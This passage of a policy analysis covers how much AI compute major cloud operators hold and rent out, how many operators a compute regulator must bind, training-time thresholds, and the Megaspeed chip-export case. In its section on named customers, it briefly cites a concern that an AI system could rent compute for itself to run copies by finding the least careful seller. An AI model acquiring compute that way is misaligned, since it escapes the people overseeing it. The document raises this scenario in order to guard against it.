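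Ownership of compute is also a poor guide to who does frontier work. The five frontier developers in Epoch AI's usage estimates had the use of about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the compute in operation if the total was 16 million. The rest went to smaller AI developers, to running models that anyone can download, and to systems such as those that choose posts and ads on Instagram. The frontier developers got nearly all of their compute from seven companies: the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. OpenAI mainly used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, Anthropic mainly used Amazon and Google, and the other three relied on their parent companies. A regulator concerned only with frontier training could therefore have managed in 2025 by binding only those seven.

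That list is getting longer. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda (Gibson 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*). Fluidstack also houses chips for Anthropic, so a complete list for frontier work would now have at least ten companies.

### Rental revenue

Revenue figures are more recent than ownership figures and easier to check, because most large cloud companies are publicly traded. Synergy put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and China's Alibaba 4% each. Together, the four hyperscalers that sell cloud services had 65%.

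Most of this money does not pay for AI chips. Cloud infrastructure includes ordinary servers, storage and databases, which explain much of Amazon's lead. For a regulator of AI compute, the shares are useful mainly for spotting large sellers missing from the ownership data. They also show how fast companies can move up. SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in that quarter and ranked ahead of long-established companies such as IBM and SAP.

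Synergy Research Group's separate figures for neoclouds come closer to the market that matters here. Its *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* put their revenue at just over $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Synergy later reported $9 billion for the fourth quarter, 223% more than a year earlier. That was 7% or 8% of all cloud spending at the time.

Some of this revenue does not come from renting out chips either. Synergy's neocloud category includes data center space and "generative AI platforms", whose customers may be paying to use a model. Core Scientific, one of its leading examples, mostly rents data center space to companies that bring their own chips. Synergy also discusses OpenAI and Anthropic under the same heading, as "platform-centric providers", but doesn't make clear how much of their revenue it counts.

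CoreWeave's results suggest that Synergy's neocloud category is quite broad. CoreWeave's revenue of $5.1 billion was about a fifth of the more than $25 billion that Synergy counted for neoclouds in 2025. If CoreWeave took in more than the next 15 American and European neoclouds together, all 16 would have taken in less than $10.2 billion, and some $15 billion would have to come from elsewhere. Smaller and Asian neoclouds could account for part of that, but model subscriptions and data center leases probably make up a good deal of it. A regulator that used the $25 billion to estimate how many chips neoclouds rent out would overestimate the number.

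### Number of firms

SemiAnalysis's list of GPU rental providers is the most useful source for the number of firms. The list grew from 124 providers to 169 in March 2025, and later to 209. It added nearly eight a month up to March 2025 and between five and six a month afterward. At the slower pace, it would reach about 280 by December 2026. SemiAnalysis has released version 3.0 of its rankings since it counted 209, so that figure is probably too low by now.

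Part of the growth must come from SemiAnalysis finding firms that already existed. The total also depends on the definition of a provider. SemiAnalysis sorts the market into traditional hyperscalers, "neocloud giants", and emerging and sovereign neoclouds, and adds brokers, platforms and aggregators that may own no chips. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* gives 131 companies for the March 2025 list, well below SemiAnalysis's own 169.

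The list also leaves out some operators on purpose, because SemiAnalysis writes for people who rent compute and has no reason to include Meta, Tesla or a university that uses its machines only for its own work. And it would not find a small reseller with a website in one language and a few dozen customers.

SemiAnalysis does not publish each provider's size, but it does estimate the combined market share of the providers it rates. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) rated 26 providers in March 2025 and estimated that they held more than 90% of the market by the value of rented GPUs. In November, SemiAnalysis rated 84 providers and put their share at 95% by volume. The rated companies include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so these percentages describe the whole rental market and not just neoclouds. The 58 additional providers apparently added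 no more than five percentage points, although the two measures differ and the market changed in between.

### How many operators for a given share

These numbers are enough for a rough coverage curve, which gives the number of operators a regulator must bind to reach a given share of compute, starting with the largest:

| Share covered | Owners, for all AI compute in the world | Sellers, for the rental market |
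|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 (Epoch AI) | 4 or 5 (rough estimate) |
| 80% | 11 to 15 (rough estimate) | 5 to 10 (rough estimate) |
| 90% | 55 to 100 (very rough estimate) | 26 or fewer (SemiAnalysis) |
| 95% | 95 to 200, if possible at all (very rough estimate) | 84 or fewer (SemiAnalysis) |

In the column for owners, only the five hyperscalers come directly from Epoch AI's data. CoreWeave and xAI bring the total to 78%. Reaching 80% takes another 400,000 H100e, which means four more companies if each has 100,000 or eight if each has 50,000. Going from 80% to 90% takes another 2 million H100e from smaller owners. The estimate for 90% assumes that the companies after the first seven average 25,000 to 50,000 H100e, and the estimate for the last five points assumes 10,000 to 25,000 each. Nobody has published the real distribution. If a few Chinese technology companies own most of China's compute,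 as seems likely, it takes fewer companies to reach 80% and 90% than estimated here.

The last row may be unattainable because smuggled chips make up between 1.5% and 8% of the world total. If the share is 8%, a regulator that bound every operator willing to identify itself, in every country, would cover only 92% of the total.

A regulator outside China might prefer to exclude Chinese-owned and smuggled chips from the total, since it cannot bind the companies that hold them. The five hyperscalers then have 76% to 82% of the remainder, or 84% to 90% with CoreWeave and xAI included. This exclusion raises the regulator's coverage figure more than adding the next 15 neoclouds would, so any official who quotes such a figure should say which total it is a share of.

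The shares at the top of the column for sellers have to be estimated. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which would be about 2.5 million H100e. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 6.9 million and rent out much of it. If they rented out all of it, they and Google would have about 9.4 million on the market. CoreWeave adds 0.85 million, and all the remaining owners outside China could add at most 1.6 to 2.9 million. On these figures, the four hyperscalers have 71% to 79% of the rental market, and CoreWeave brings the total to between 78% and 86%. Microsoft and Amazon use some of their chips themselves, so the real shares are probably a little lower.

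The table uses SemiAnalysis's totals of 26 and 84 providers as upper limits for 90% and 95%. SemiAnalysis did not choose the providers purely by size, so a regulator that picked the largest ones might need fewer.

After the first few companies, each additional provider adds much less market share. In November 2025, the 125 providers that SemiAnalysis tracked but did not rate shared the last 5% of the market by volume. If volume means chips and the whole rental market is about 12.5 million H100e, those 125 average about 5,000 H100e each. Some are marketplaces with no chips, so others must have more. A company with 5,000 H100e hardly affects a national total, but it could easily serve a customer who wants 2,000 chips.

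### Where the larger neoclouds are based

A short list is less useful if half the companies on it answer to another government. The hyperscalers are all American. The neoclouds are more mixed. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), a Russian report on Synergy's figures, names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale as the fastest growing in the third quarter of 2026. With Lambda and IREN, which also have large contracts, they divide up like this:

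| Home country | Neoclouds |
|---|---|
| United States | CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Together AI |
| United Kingdom | Nscale |
| Netherlands | Nebius |
| Australia | IREN |
| Hard to place | Fluidstack |

Fluidstack started in Britain, but its five large leased sites are in the United States. Nebius has its head office in Amsterdam, and its shares trade in New York. *NEOCLOUD业绩暴增 算力租赁订单规模持续扩张* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, calls it a North American company. A regulator should therefore determine each company's legal home from official filings, not press reports.

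The American group is far larger because of CoreWeave, which had revenue of $2.575 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than four times Nebius's $582 million. But the foreign companies are growing quickly. Nebius's revenue rose 454% from a year earlier, compared with 112% for CoreWeave.

Further down the list, more of the operators are probably outside the United States. Nvidia says its sovereign AI business comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. An operator's chips can also be in a different country from its head office, as with Nscale's Texas cluster. Epoch AI does not break down its ownership data by location, and its separate database of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

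### Which way the market is moving

The hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. During 2025, however, neocloud revenue more than tripled while the cloud market as a whole grew by less than 43%. These trends seem to conflict on whether power was shifting toward the hyperscalers or away from them.

Comparing neoclouds with AI compute instead of with the cloud market resolves most of the puzzle. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a neocloud had to triple just to keep its share. CoreWeave went from about 250,000 H100e in operation to 781,000, which is 3.1 times as many, and its share of the world's compute stayed just under 4%. Synergy's 223% growth figure means neocloud revenue was 3.2 times what it had been a year before. The cloud market grew more slowly because most of it is older business. Its generative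 AI services were growing faster than CoreWeave, at 165% a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026).

Revenue also leaves out the compute that companies keep for themselves. When Meta buys 100,000 chips to train models and choose advertisements, the hyperscalers' share of compute rises, but the purchase adds no cloud revenue. The same is true of the chips that Google uses in-house. Neocloud capacity that Microsoft resells, however, can be counted twice, once in each company's revenue. China's share of compute also fell over the period, so the hyperscalers could gain their eight points without taking them from neoclouds, and both groups had room to grow.

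The direction may have changed in 2026. Nvidia had said that customers other than its five largest led its growth in the quarter to January. According to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of data center products in the quarter Nvidia reported in November, 71% more than a year earlier, and other customers bought $47.5 billion, 195% more. These growth rates imply that the other customers' share rose from about 31% to 44% in a year. Neoclouds made only some of those purchases, because the group, which Nvidia calls "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise", also includes manufacturers and other ordinary businesses. Nvidia's "hyperscale" category is probably also wider than the five companies in Epoch AI's data, since it works out at 69% of sales in late 2025, while Epoch AI gives the five between 55% and 60% for that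 year.

The cloud market shows a smaller shift of the same kind. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of it in the third quarter of 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 their share was back at 61%.

The main evidence on the other side is that the hyperscalers design many of their own chips, which do not show up in Nvidia's sales. Some analysts expect more than 4 million TPUs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. If all were of the current type, each equal to about 2.3 H100s, they would add over 9 million H100e, almost half the world's total at the end of 2025. Google will not own all of them. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to buy 10% to 20% of the year's TPUs and plans to change how it assigns them.

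Ownership shares can change quickly when the total grows this fast. If the world's AI compute tripled again in 2026, as Epoch AI's projection implies, two thirds of the year-end total would be new. If the hyperscalers got 60% of that new compute, their share of the total would fall from 71% to about 64%, roughly where it was in early 2024, and the regulator would need to bind several more companies to reach 70%. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI has not yet published final ownership figures for any part of 2026, but the hyperscalers' share has probably at least stopped rising.

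Tighter funding could slow the neoclouds' growth. Nvidia has helped many of them grow, and its lease commitments include $32 billion directly with neoclouds. In November 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company would be "disciplined & selective" about further support. This may already be affecting sales, since the share of Nvidia's sales going to the group that includes neoclouds fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter. Gibson reports that the research firm GlobalData expects companies without strong backers to merge or find a buyer, and to do so faster if the planned stock market listings of Nscale and Lambda disappoint. These deals would leave the regulator with fewer companies to bind, but they would reduce the compute outside the hyperscalers only if a hyperscaler was the buyer.

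## Setting a coverage target

A regulator that binds the five hyperscalers covers 71% of the world's AI compute. Whether that is enough depends on the rule's purpose. A government can tolerate gaps if it wants a general picture of frontier development, but a single uncovered seller can defeat a rule meant to keep a particular company away from AI chips.

| Purpose | What decides success | Whom the rule must bind |
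|---|---|---|
| See most frontier development | How much of the frontier developers' compute comes from bound operators | The main suppliers of a few developers |
| See every training run above a set size | The largest cluster outside the rule | Every operator with enough chips for such a run |
| Deny compute to named customers | The least careful seller outside the rule | Nearly every seller |

### Seeing most frontier development

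A government may want to know how much compute the leading developers have, how fast it is growing and roughly when a large training run is under way. Missing a tenth of that compute would do little harm, so a sensible target is a percentage of the compute that frontier developers use. More than half of all AI chips do other work. If the target counted those chips too, the regulator could raise its coverage by binding a company that only ranks posts and ads, but it would learn nothing about frontier models.

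A rule for the five hyperscalers alone would have covered between 77% and 90% of the 6.1 million H100e that the five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, which has its own data centers, accounted for 10% of that compute. CoreWeave had another 781,000 H100e in operation, which would be 13% of the total if frontier developers used all of it, though the rule would have covered the part that went through Microsoft. Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX would have brought coverage close to 100%.

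A rule covering only the hyperscalers would probably miss more today. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The regulator would have to review its list whenever a large developer signed with a new supplier, though contracts of this size usually make the news.

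The share of all AI compute may become a better guide in time. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Chip production would start to limit them well before then.

### How long a training run takes

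If the government wants to see every training run above a set size, the average operator matters less than the largest cluster outside the rule. The time that a cluster needs for a run is:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% in large runs, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. For 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization and the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the cluster's speed is:

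10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as long, about 290 days. The same calculation for other clusters, counting each H100e as one H100, gives:

| Cluster (H100e) | Comparable operator | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Rough average of the small providers that SemiAnalysis tracks but does not rate | 59 days | 1.6 years | 8 years |
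| 10,000 | | 29 days | 290 days | 4 years |
| 25,000 | Mid-sized neocloud, low estimate | 12 days | 117 days | 1.6 years |
| 50,000 | Mid-sized neocloud, high estimate | 6 days | 59 days | 290 days |
| 300,000 | SpaceX's Colossus 1 | 1 day | 10 days | 49 days |

The training times for neoclouds are optimistic, because a company with 50,000 H100e may have them spread across several buildings and may have already rented most of them to other customers. Utilization of 30% would make every run a third longer. But a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can do the same number of operations in roughly half the time.

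Very long runs are also unattractive because a competitor who starts six months later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI has modeled this trade-off and thinks that the trend toward longer runs, which contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, could end around 2027. But for a developer that cannot rent from a large operator at all, 290 days on a small cluster may be the best option.

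A regulator can solve the formula for the number of chips to find which operators it needs to cover. Suppose it wants to be sure that nobody can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP unseen within 90 days. Such a run takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilization. For runs of up to a year, the number falls to about 8,000.

The ownership estimates put a ceiling on how many companies this could involve. Outside China, owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI had between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. At most 49 to 89 of them could have had the 32,500 chips needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The real number was probably much lower, since hundreds of smaller firms held some of the total. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes only 3,250 chips, which raises the ceiling to between 490 and 890 companies, more than the 209 providers on SemiAnalysis's list. Lowering the threshold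 tenfold could therefore extend the rule from a few dozen companies to almost all of them. Both ceilings are a year old, and the world's compute may have tripled since.

### The size of current frontier runs

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take four years on a cluster of 10,000 H100s and three months on one of 160,000.

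A cluster of 160,000 H100s is about 1% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. A rule that covered 95% of the world's compute could leave out enough for almost five simultaneous training runs on clusters that size, if the rest were in large clusters. So a regulator concerned with individual runs should look at the largest cluster outside the rule rather than the percentage of compute covered. If the rule bound only the five hyperscalers, Colossus 1 would be outside it and could repeat the Grok 4 run in seven weeks.

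Many leading models need much less, as a disclosure in December 2026 showed. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that the models under 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the state of the art. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure also counts the later stages of training, in which a developer teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

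This makes mid-sized operators relevant. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 25,000 H100s about 59 days, so a neocloud with that many might have hosted the training of some Claude models, if its chips were on one fast network and free for two months. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in the revoked US executive order would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

backslashN concludes that the news is very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish their training methods on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster big enough to make dangerous use of them. If smaller clusters will do, the assumption fails sooner. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish wrote "most", which leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for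 Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger run due to start in January 2027.

Nesov's main point is that the coverage target depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. If the methods developed in 2026 make training three times as efficient, as Nesov estimates, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. That is a fair reply for now, but the safe margin can shrink quickly. The same improvement would cut the time 10,000 H100s need to train such a model from 2.4 years to 290 days. A regulator therefore has to lower its threshold as methods improve, even while the largest runs keep growing.

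Small clusters still have far less compute than the largest ones. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs in a month. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so 10,000 H100s would need about two months for one run of that size. A small operator's customer can repeat the training runs leading companies did a few years ago, but has little compute for the many experiments that precede a new frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than final training runs.

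Some developers would rather limit models by a different measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that refer partly to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's response, including the company's own figures, and discusses the drawbacks. Compute operators could do little to enforce such a limit, because they can count chip-hours but normally cannot see a customer's model. The regulator would have to get the loss from the developer.

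### Training across several sites

The training-time formula treats a cluster as a single machine, but the largest clusters are outgrowing single buildings. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect data centers in different regions. Epoch AI also expects that developers who can no longer extend their training runs may spread them over more clusters.

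A customer might still struggle to combine a dozen small neoclouds. A company like Google controls its sites and can pay for fast connections between them, whereas independent operators may have different chips, different software and only ordinary internet links. Even so, treating every operator below 32,500 H100e as harmless would be unwise. If a customer could use three operators with 11,000 H100e each as one cluster, all three would matter for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

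The regulator should add up all of a company's sites and periodically check how well training works across unrelated operators. If such training becomes routine, the largest single unbound cluster will no longer be a useful measure, and the total capacity outside the rule will matter more. The regulator would then need to track each customer's combined use across operators, which no single operator could measure.

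### Keeping compute from named customers

A sanctioned company that wants 2,000 chips needs about 0.01% of the world's compute and only one willing seller. Rules that cover 95% of compute could still leave it more than a hundred sellers to try outside those rules.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the problem. Suppose that a front company applies to each of the 125 small providers that SemiAnalysis tracked but did not rate, and that each has only a 2% chance of accepting it without a proper check. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one accepts is:

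1 − 0.98^125 = 92%

With five providers, it would be less than 10%. The 2% is invented, and some of the 125 own no chips, but the result shows why a determined customer can still get what it wants from a long tail of mostly honest companies.

Denying compute to sanctioned customers can be useful even if they still get some. Egan and Heim argue that a Chinese company with a small number of controlled chips is unlikely to be a strategic concern, because it gains nothing over what China already has. With 2,000 H100s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about five months. A rule that limited sanctioned customers to clusters of that size would slow them considerably, even if it never cut them off.

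Other dangerous users may need less compute. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system could try to rent compute for itself, for example to run copies, and they want operators to verify that a real legal entity is behind every account. Such a system could start with little compute and would have good reason to look for the least careful seller.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the clearest case of an operator whose importance had little to do with its share of compute. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its founding in 2023 and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of helping to move advanced Nvidia chips to China, but this remains an allegation, and the criminal investigation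 was still open in mid-November 2026.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person the next month, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead. On November 23, 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, several affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba on its trade blacklist, so exporters need a license to send them AI chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that officials cited a significant risk that the companies would divert the chips, a finding that requires less than proof that they had done so.

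Internal documents also give good evidence of the size of the business. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the documents, which list 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and record US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. The entries include a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems. Both amended an agreement to supply the Alibaba subsidiary with computing power from data centers abroad.

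The documents do not show any hardware reaching China and do not name the final users of the computing power. Until recently, US rules did not fully cover Chinese companies that rented chips abroad, so some or all of this business may have been legal. Alibaba says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

The allegation of smuggling is more serious and less certain. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says the founder has had no role at the company since August 2025 (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). In December 2025 it said that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip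 Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). The trade ministry has since said that it never cleared Megaspeed, and is checking with Malaysian customs whether the company sent imported chips on to other countries (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026).

Nvidia's account has problems too. The company says that it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that an investigation debunked the claims of diversion. But Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia that November, according to Malaysian trade records. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes these findings by Bloomberg, which also found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners by 50,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data center operators with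 Megaspeed hardware, but two of them said they had none.

A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the November imports amount to some 44,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The order for 440 systems was probably larger. At $3.45 million each, the systems look like racks of 72 chips, which would make about 32,000 chips, or 0.4% of the world's compute. Adding Megaspeed to a regulator's list would barely change the share of compute covered. But whether it smuggled chips or only rented them out, Megaspeed may have been one of the most important operators in the world for a government that wants to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

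Smuggling as a whole is small relative to worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

However, Megaspeed's November imports came to 44,000 H100e, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 67 days if they were on one network. A rule covering every operator able to do that within 90 days would have included Megaspeed, as long as the rule applied to data centers in Southeast Asia. The case therefore supports a list of several dozen operators better than one of several hundred.

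### When customers leave bound operators

Coverage can also fall because of the rule itself. Customers may move from bound operators to unbound ones to avoid identity checks, paperwork or delays. If 71% of the relevant demand starts with bound operators and a fifth of it leaves, coverage falls to:

71% × (1 − 0.2) = 57%

A regulator that expects a fifth of the covered compute to leave and wants to end up with 70% coverage has to start with 87.5%. By the estimates for owners worldwide, that means binding between 15 and 100 companies instead of five.

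A fifth would be a lot to move, at least at first. It is about 2.8 million H100e, nearly as much as the high estimate for the combined compute of all owners outside China other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. Most of those owners' chips are already in use. If operators outside the rule had 29% of the world's compute and a tenth of it were free, customers could move at most 2.9% of the world's compute to them, and coverage would fall only from 71% to 68%. Google and Meta also use many of their own chips in-house and have no reason to move that work to other operators.

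Spare capacity has been scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour has risen by about 30% this year, mainly because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Long contracts also discourage customers from switching providers, because a developer that has committed to pay for a cluster for three years would have to pay twice if it moved its work elsewhere.

Customers with large training runs have fewer alternatives than the number of chips at small operators suggests. These customers need thousands of chips on one fast network, and many small operators have only separate servers or small clusters. Customers also have to trust the operator with the finished model. A company that has spent $200 million on training is unlikely to leave the result with an operator it hardly knows just to avoid filling in a form, especially one that requires only its name and owners.

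These obstacles are weaker for new business. If the world's compute triples in a year, customers can freely choose a supplier for the two thirds that is new. Suppose all existing customers stay, but a fifth of the new demand that would have gone to bound operators goes elsewhere. Starting from 100 units of compute, the bound operators keep their 71 and get 114 of the 200 new ones instead of 142. The rule would have pushed investment toward unbound operators, and coverage would fall from 71% to 62% (185 of 300 units) in a year.

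The average also doesn't show which customers leave. A registration check by a cloud company barely affects an ordinary AI startup, but it cuts off a front company for a sanctioned buyer. Suspicious customers might account for 1% of the compute that bound operators supply. If four fifths of them left and everyone else stayed, coverage would fall only from 71% to 70.4%, even though the regulator had lost most of the customers it wanted to find.

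Customers can also move to another country. Heim and colleagues think their scheme's success depends on several governments adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Egan and Heim are more willing to start with the United States alone, since American companies supply so much of the market and the country influences the chip supply chain. Both papers favor international agreement in the long run. Whether the United States could act alone in the first years depends largely on how much free capacity there is abroad, and in 2026 there does not seem to be much.

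### Whether a few large firms are enough

Supporters of a short list can point to the cost of large training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At a neocloud price of $4 an hour, renting the chips alone costs about $280 million. Few customers can pay that and few operators can supply that much compute, so a regulator can learn about most such deals from a handful of companies. Heim and colleagues want to limit the duties to providers that can support AI work on this scale. They expect this to have little effect on competition, because the rule would leave out ordinary cloud companies and their customers.

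A longer list might also weaken supervision. A regulator with 20 inspectors can get to know ten companies well, but with 200 it would mostly be processing paperwork. Compliance costs would take up a larger share of small operators' revenue, and some would probably leave the market or sell to a larger competitor. The hyperscalers that the rule was meant to supervise would then gain market share.

The case against a short list has become stronger in 2026. McCandlish's disclosure implies that an operator with 25,000 chips could have trained some of the year's leading models. Megaspeed, starting from nothing, won billions of dollars in contracts within about two years, which is less time than many governments take to pass a law. In a market that triples every year, an operator with 10,000 H100e can have 30,000 a year later just by keeping its market share, which shortens a 10^26 FLOP training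 run from 290 days to 98.

Supporters can answer that a developer able to make a frontier model with 25,000 chips is still easy to recognize, because it needs rare staff, good data and a great deal of compute for experiments. The government also already knows where to find companies such as Anthropic. This argument is convincing for established companies, but less so for a group that has stolen a model or copied published methods, since that group can skip many of the experiments.

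They can also say that Megaspeed drew scrutiny even without a registration rule. Nvidia had approved it, the Commerce Department was investigating it from 2024, and inspectors visited it in 2025, so more forms might not have helped. This is a good argument against expecting too much from registration. But the government had to ask Nvidia how many chips Megaspeed had bought, and the answer was apparently 50,000 short. A duty to report chips and large customers would have given officials a second count to compare with Nvidia's.

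The right length for the list therefore depends on its purpose. About ten companies are probably enough for a general view of frontier development. Seeing every run of 10^26 FLOP takes perhaps a few dozen, and more if the threshold falls. A short list cannot keep compute from named customers, because they will go to providers that are not on it.

A reporting duty makes dishonest operators easier to prosecute, though it will not stop them from lying, which is the strongest objection to a long list of covered providers. An operator that knowingly serves a sanctioned customer can enter a false name. But to prove the report false, prosecutors only need to show that the chips or the customer were not where the operator said they were, whereas to prove smuggling they have to trace chips across several borders.

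## Choosing the unit and level of a size cutoff

A regulator that wants to bind ten companies can name them. If it wants to bind several dozen, or to catch a new company like Megaspeed in its first year, it needs a size cutoff, made up of a number and a unit such as chips, megawatts or euros. The unit can matter as much as the number. A neocloud with 40 employees and 4,000 H100s, split evenly between two buildings, would earn about $140 million a year if it rented out every chip all year at $4 an hour. It would be small by staff and large by turnover, and the cluster in each building would have about 2% of the computing speed that the United States set as a reporting threshold in 2023.

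### What a cutoff can measure

| Unit | Whom it spares | How to stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one cluster | Operators with many small clusters | Divide a site into separate networks |
| Chips held | Resellers and marketplaces | Hold the chips through several companies |
| Chips bought per year | Operators that already have their chips | Buy in December and again in January |
| Compute sold to one customer | Operators without large customers | The customer divides its work among operators |
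| Power draw | Small sites | Spread the chips over more sites |
| Staff or turnover | Firms with few employees or little revenue | Contract out the work |
| Designation by a regulator | Everyone the regulator has not named | Avoid attention |

A rule can stop some of this by adding up all sites and companies under common control, but that doesn't help when the customer divides the work.

Size cutoffs usually apply to the operator. Egan and Heim apply theirs to the customer, which leaves out small operators without a separate exemption. For example, one customer would have to rent all the chips at a company with 5,000 H100-equivalents for 1.6 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Companies that use their own chips have no customers to whom the cutoff could apply, so Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might keep similar records of their in-house use.

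To catch customers who split their work among operators, Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. An operator would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. Heim and Egan also want operators to report every six months how much compute they sell to each region, including sales below the threshold. A sudden rise in small rentals by customers in China might then be visible even if no single customer stood out.

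Power is the easiest unit for outsiders to check, because a large site needs a grid connection and the utility knows its size. A 2025 White House order on data center permits uses a power cutoff to decide who gets help with building, not who has to report. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. That much power can run about 68,000 H100s at the 1,472 watts per GPU implied by CoreWeave's early disclosures. It can run 44,000 GB300s, which together are as fast as 111,000 H100s, at the ratio Nscale plans in Texas (234 megawatts for 104,000 chips). A power cutoff also has to specify AI work in some way, since a bitcoin mine can draw as much.

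### The 2023 reporting line for clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 based its cutoff on the speed of a single cluster. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that met the cutoff had to report the cluster's location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in one data center, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The machines had to be "transitively connected", so two servers belonged to the same cluster even if data had to pass through a third server to get from one to the other.

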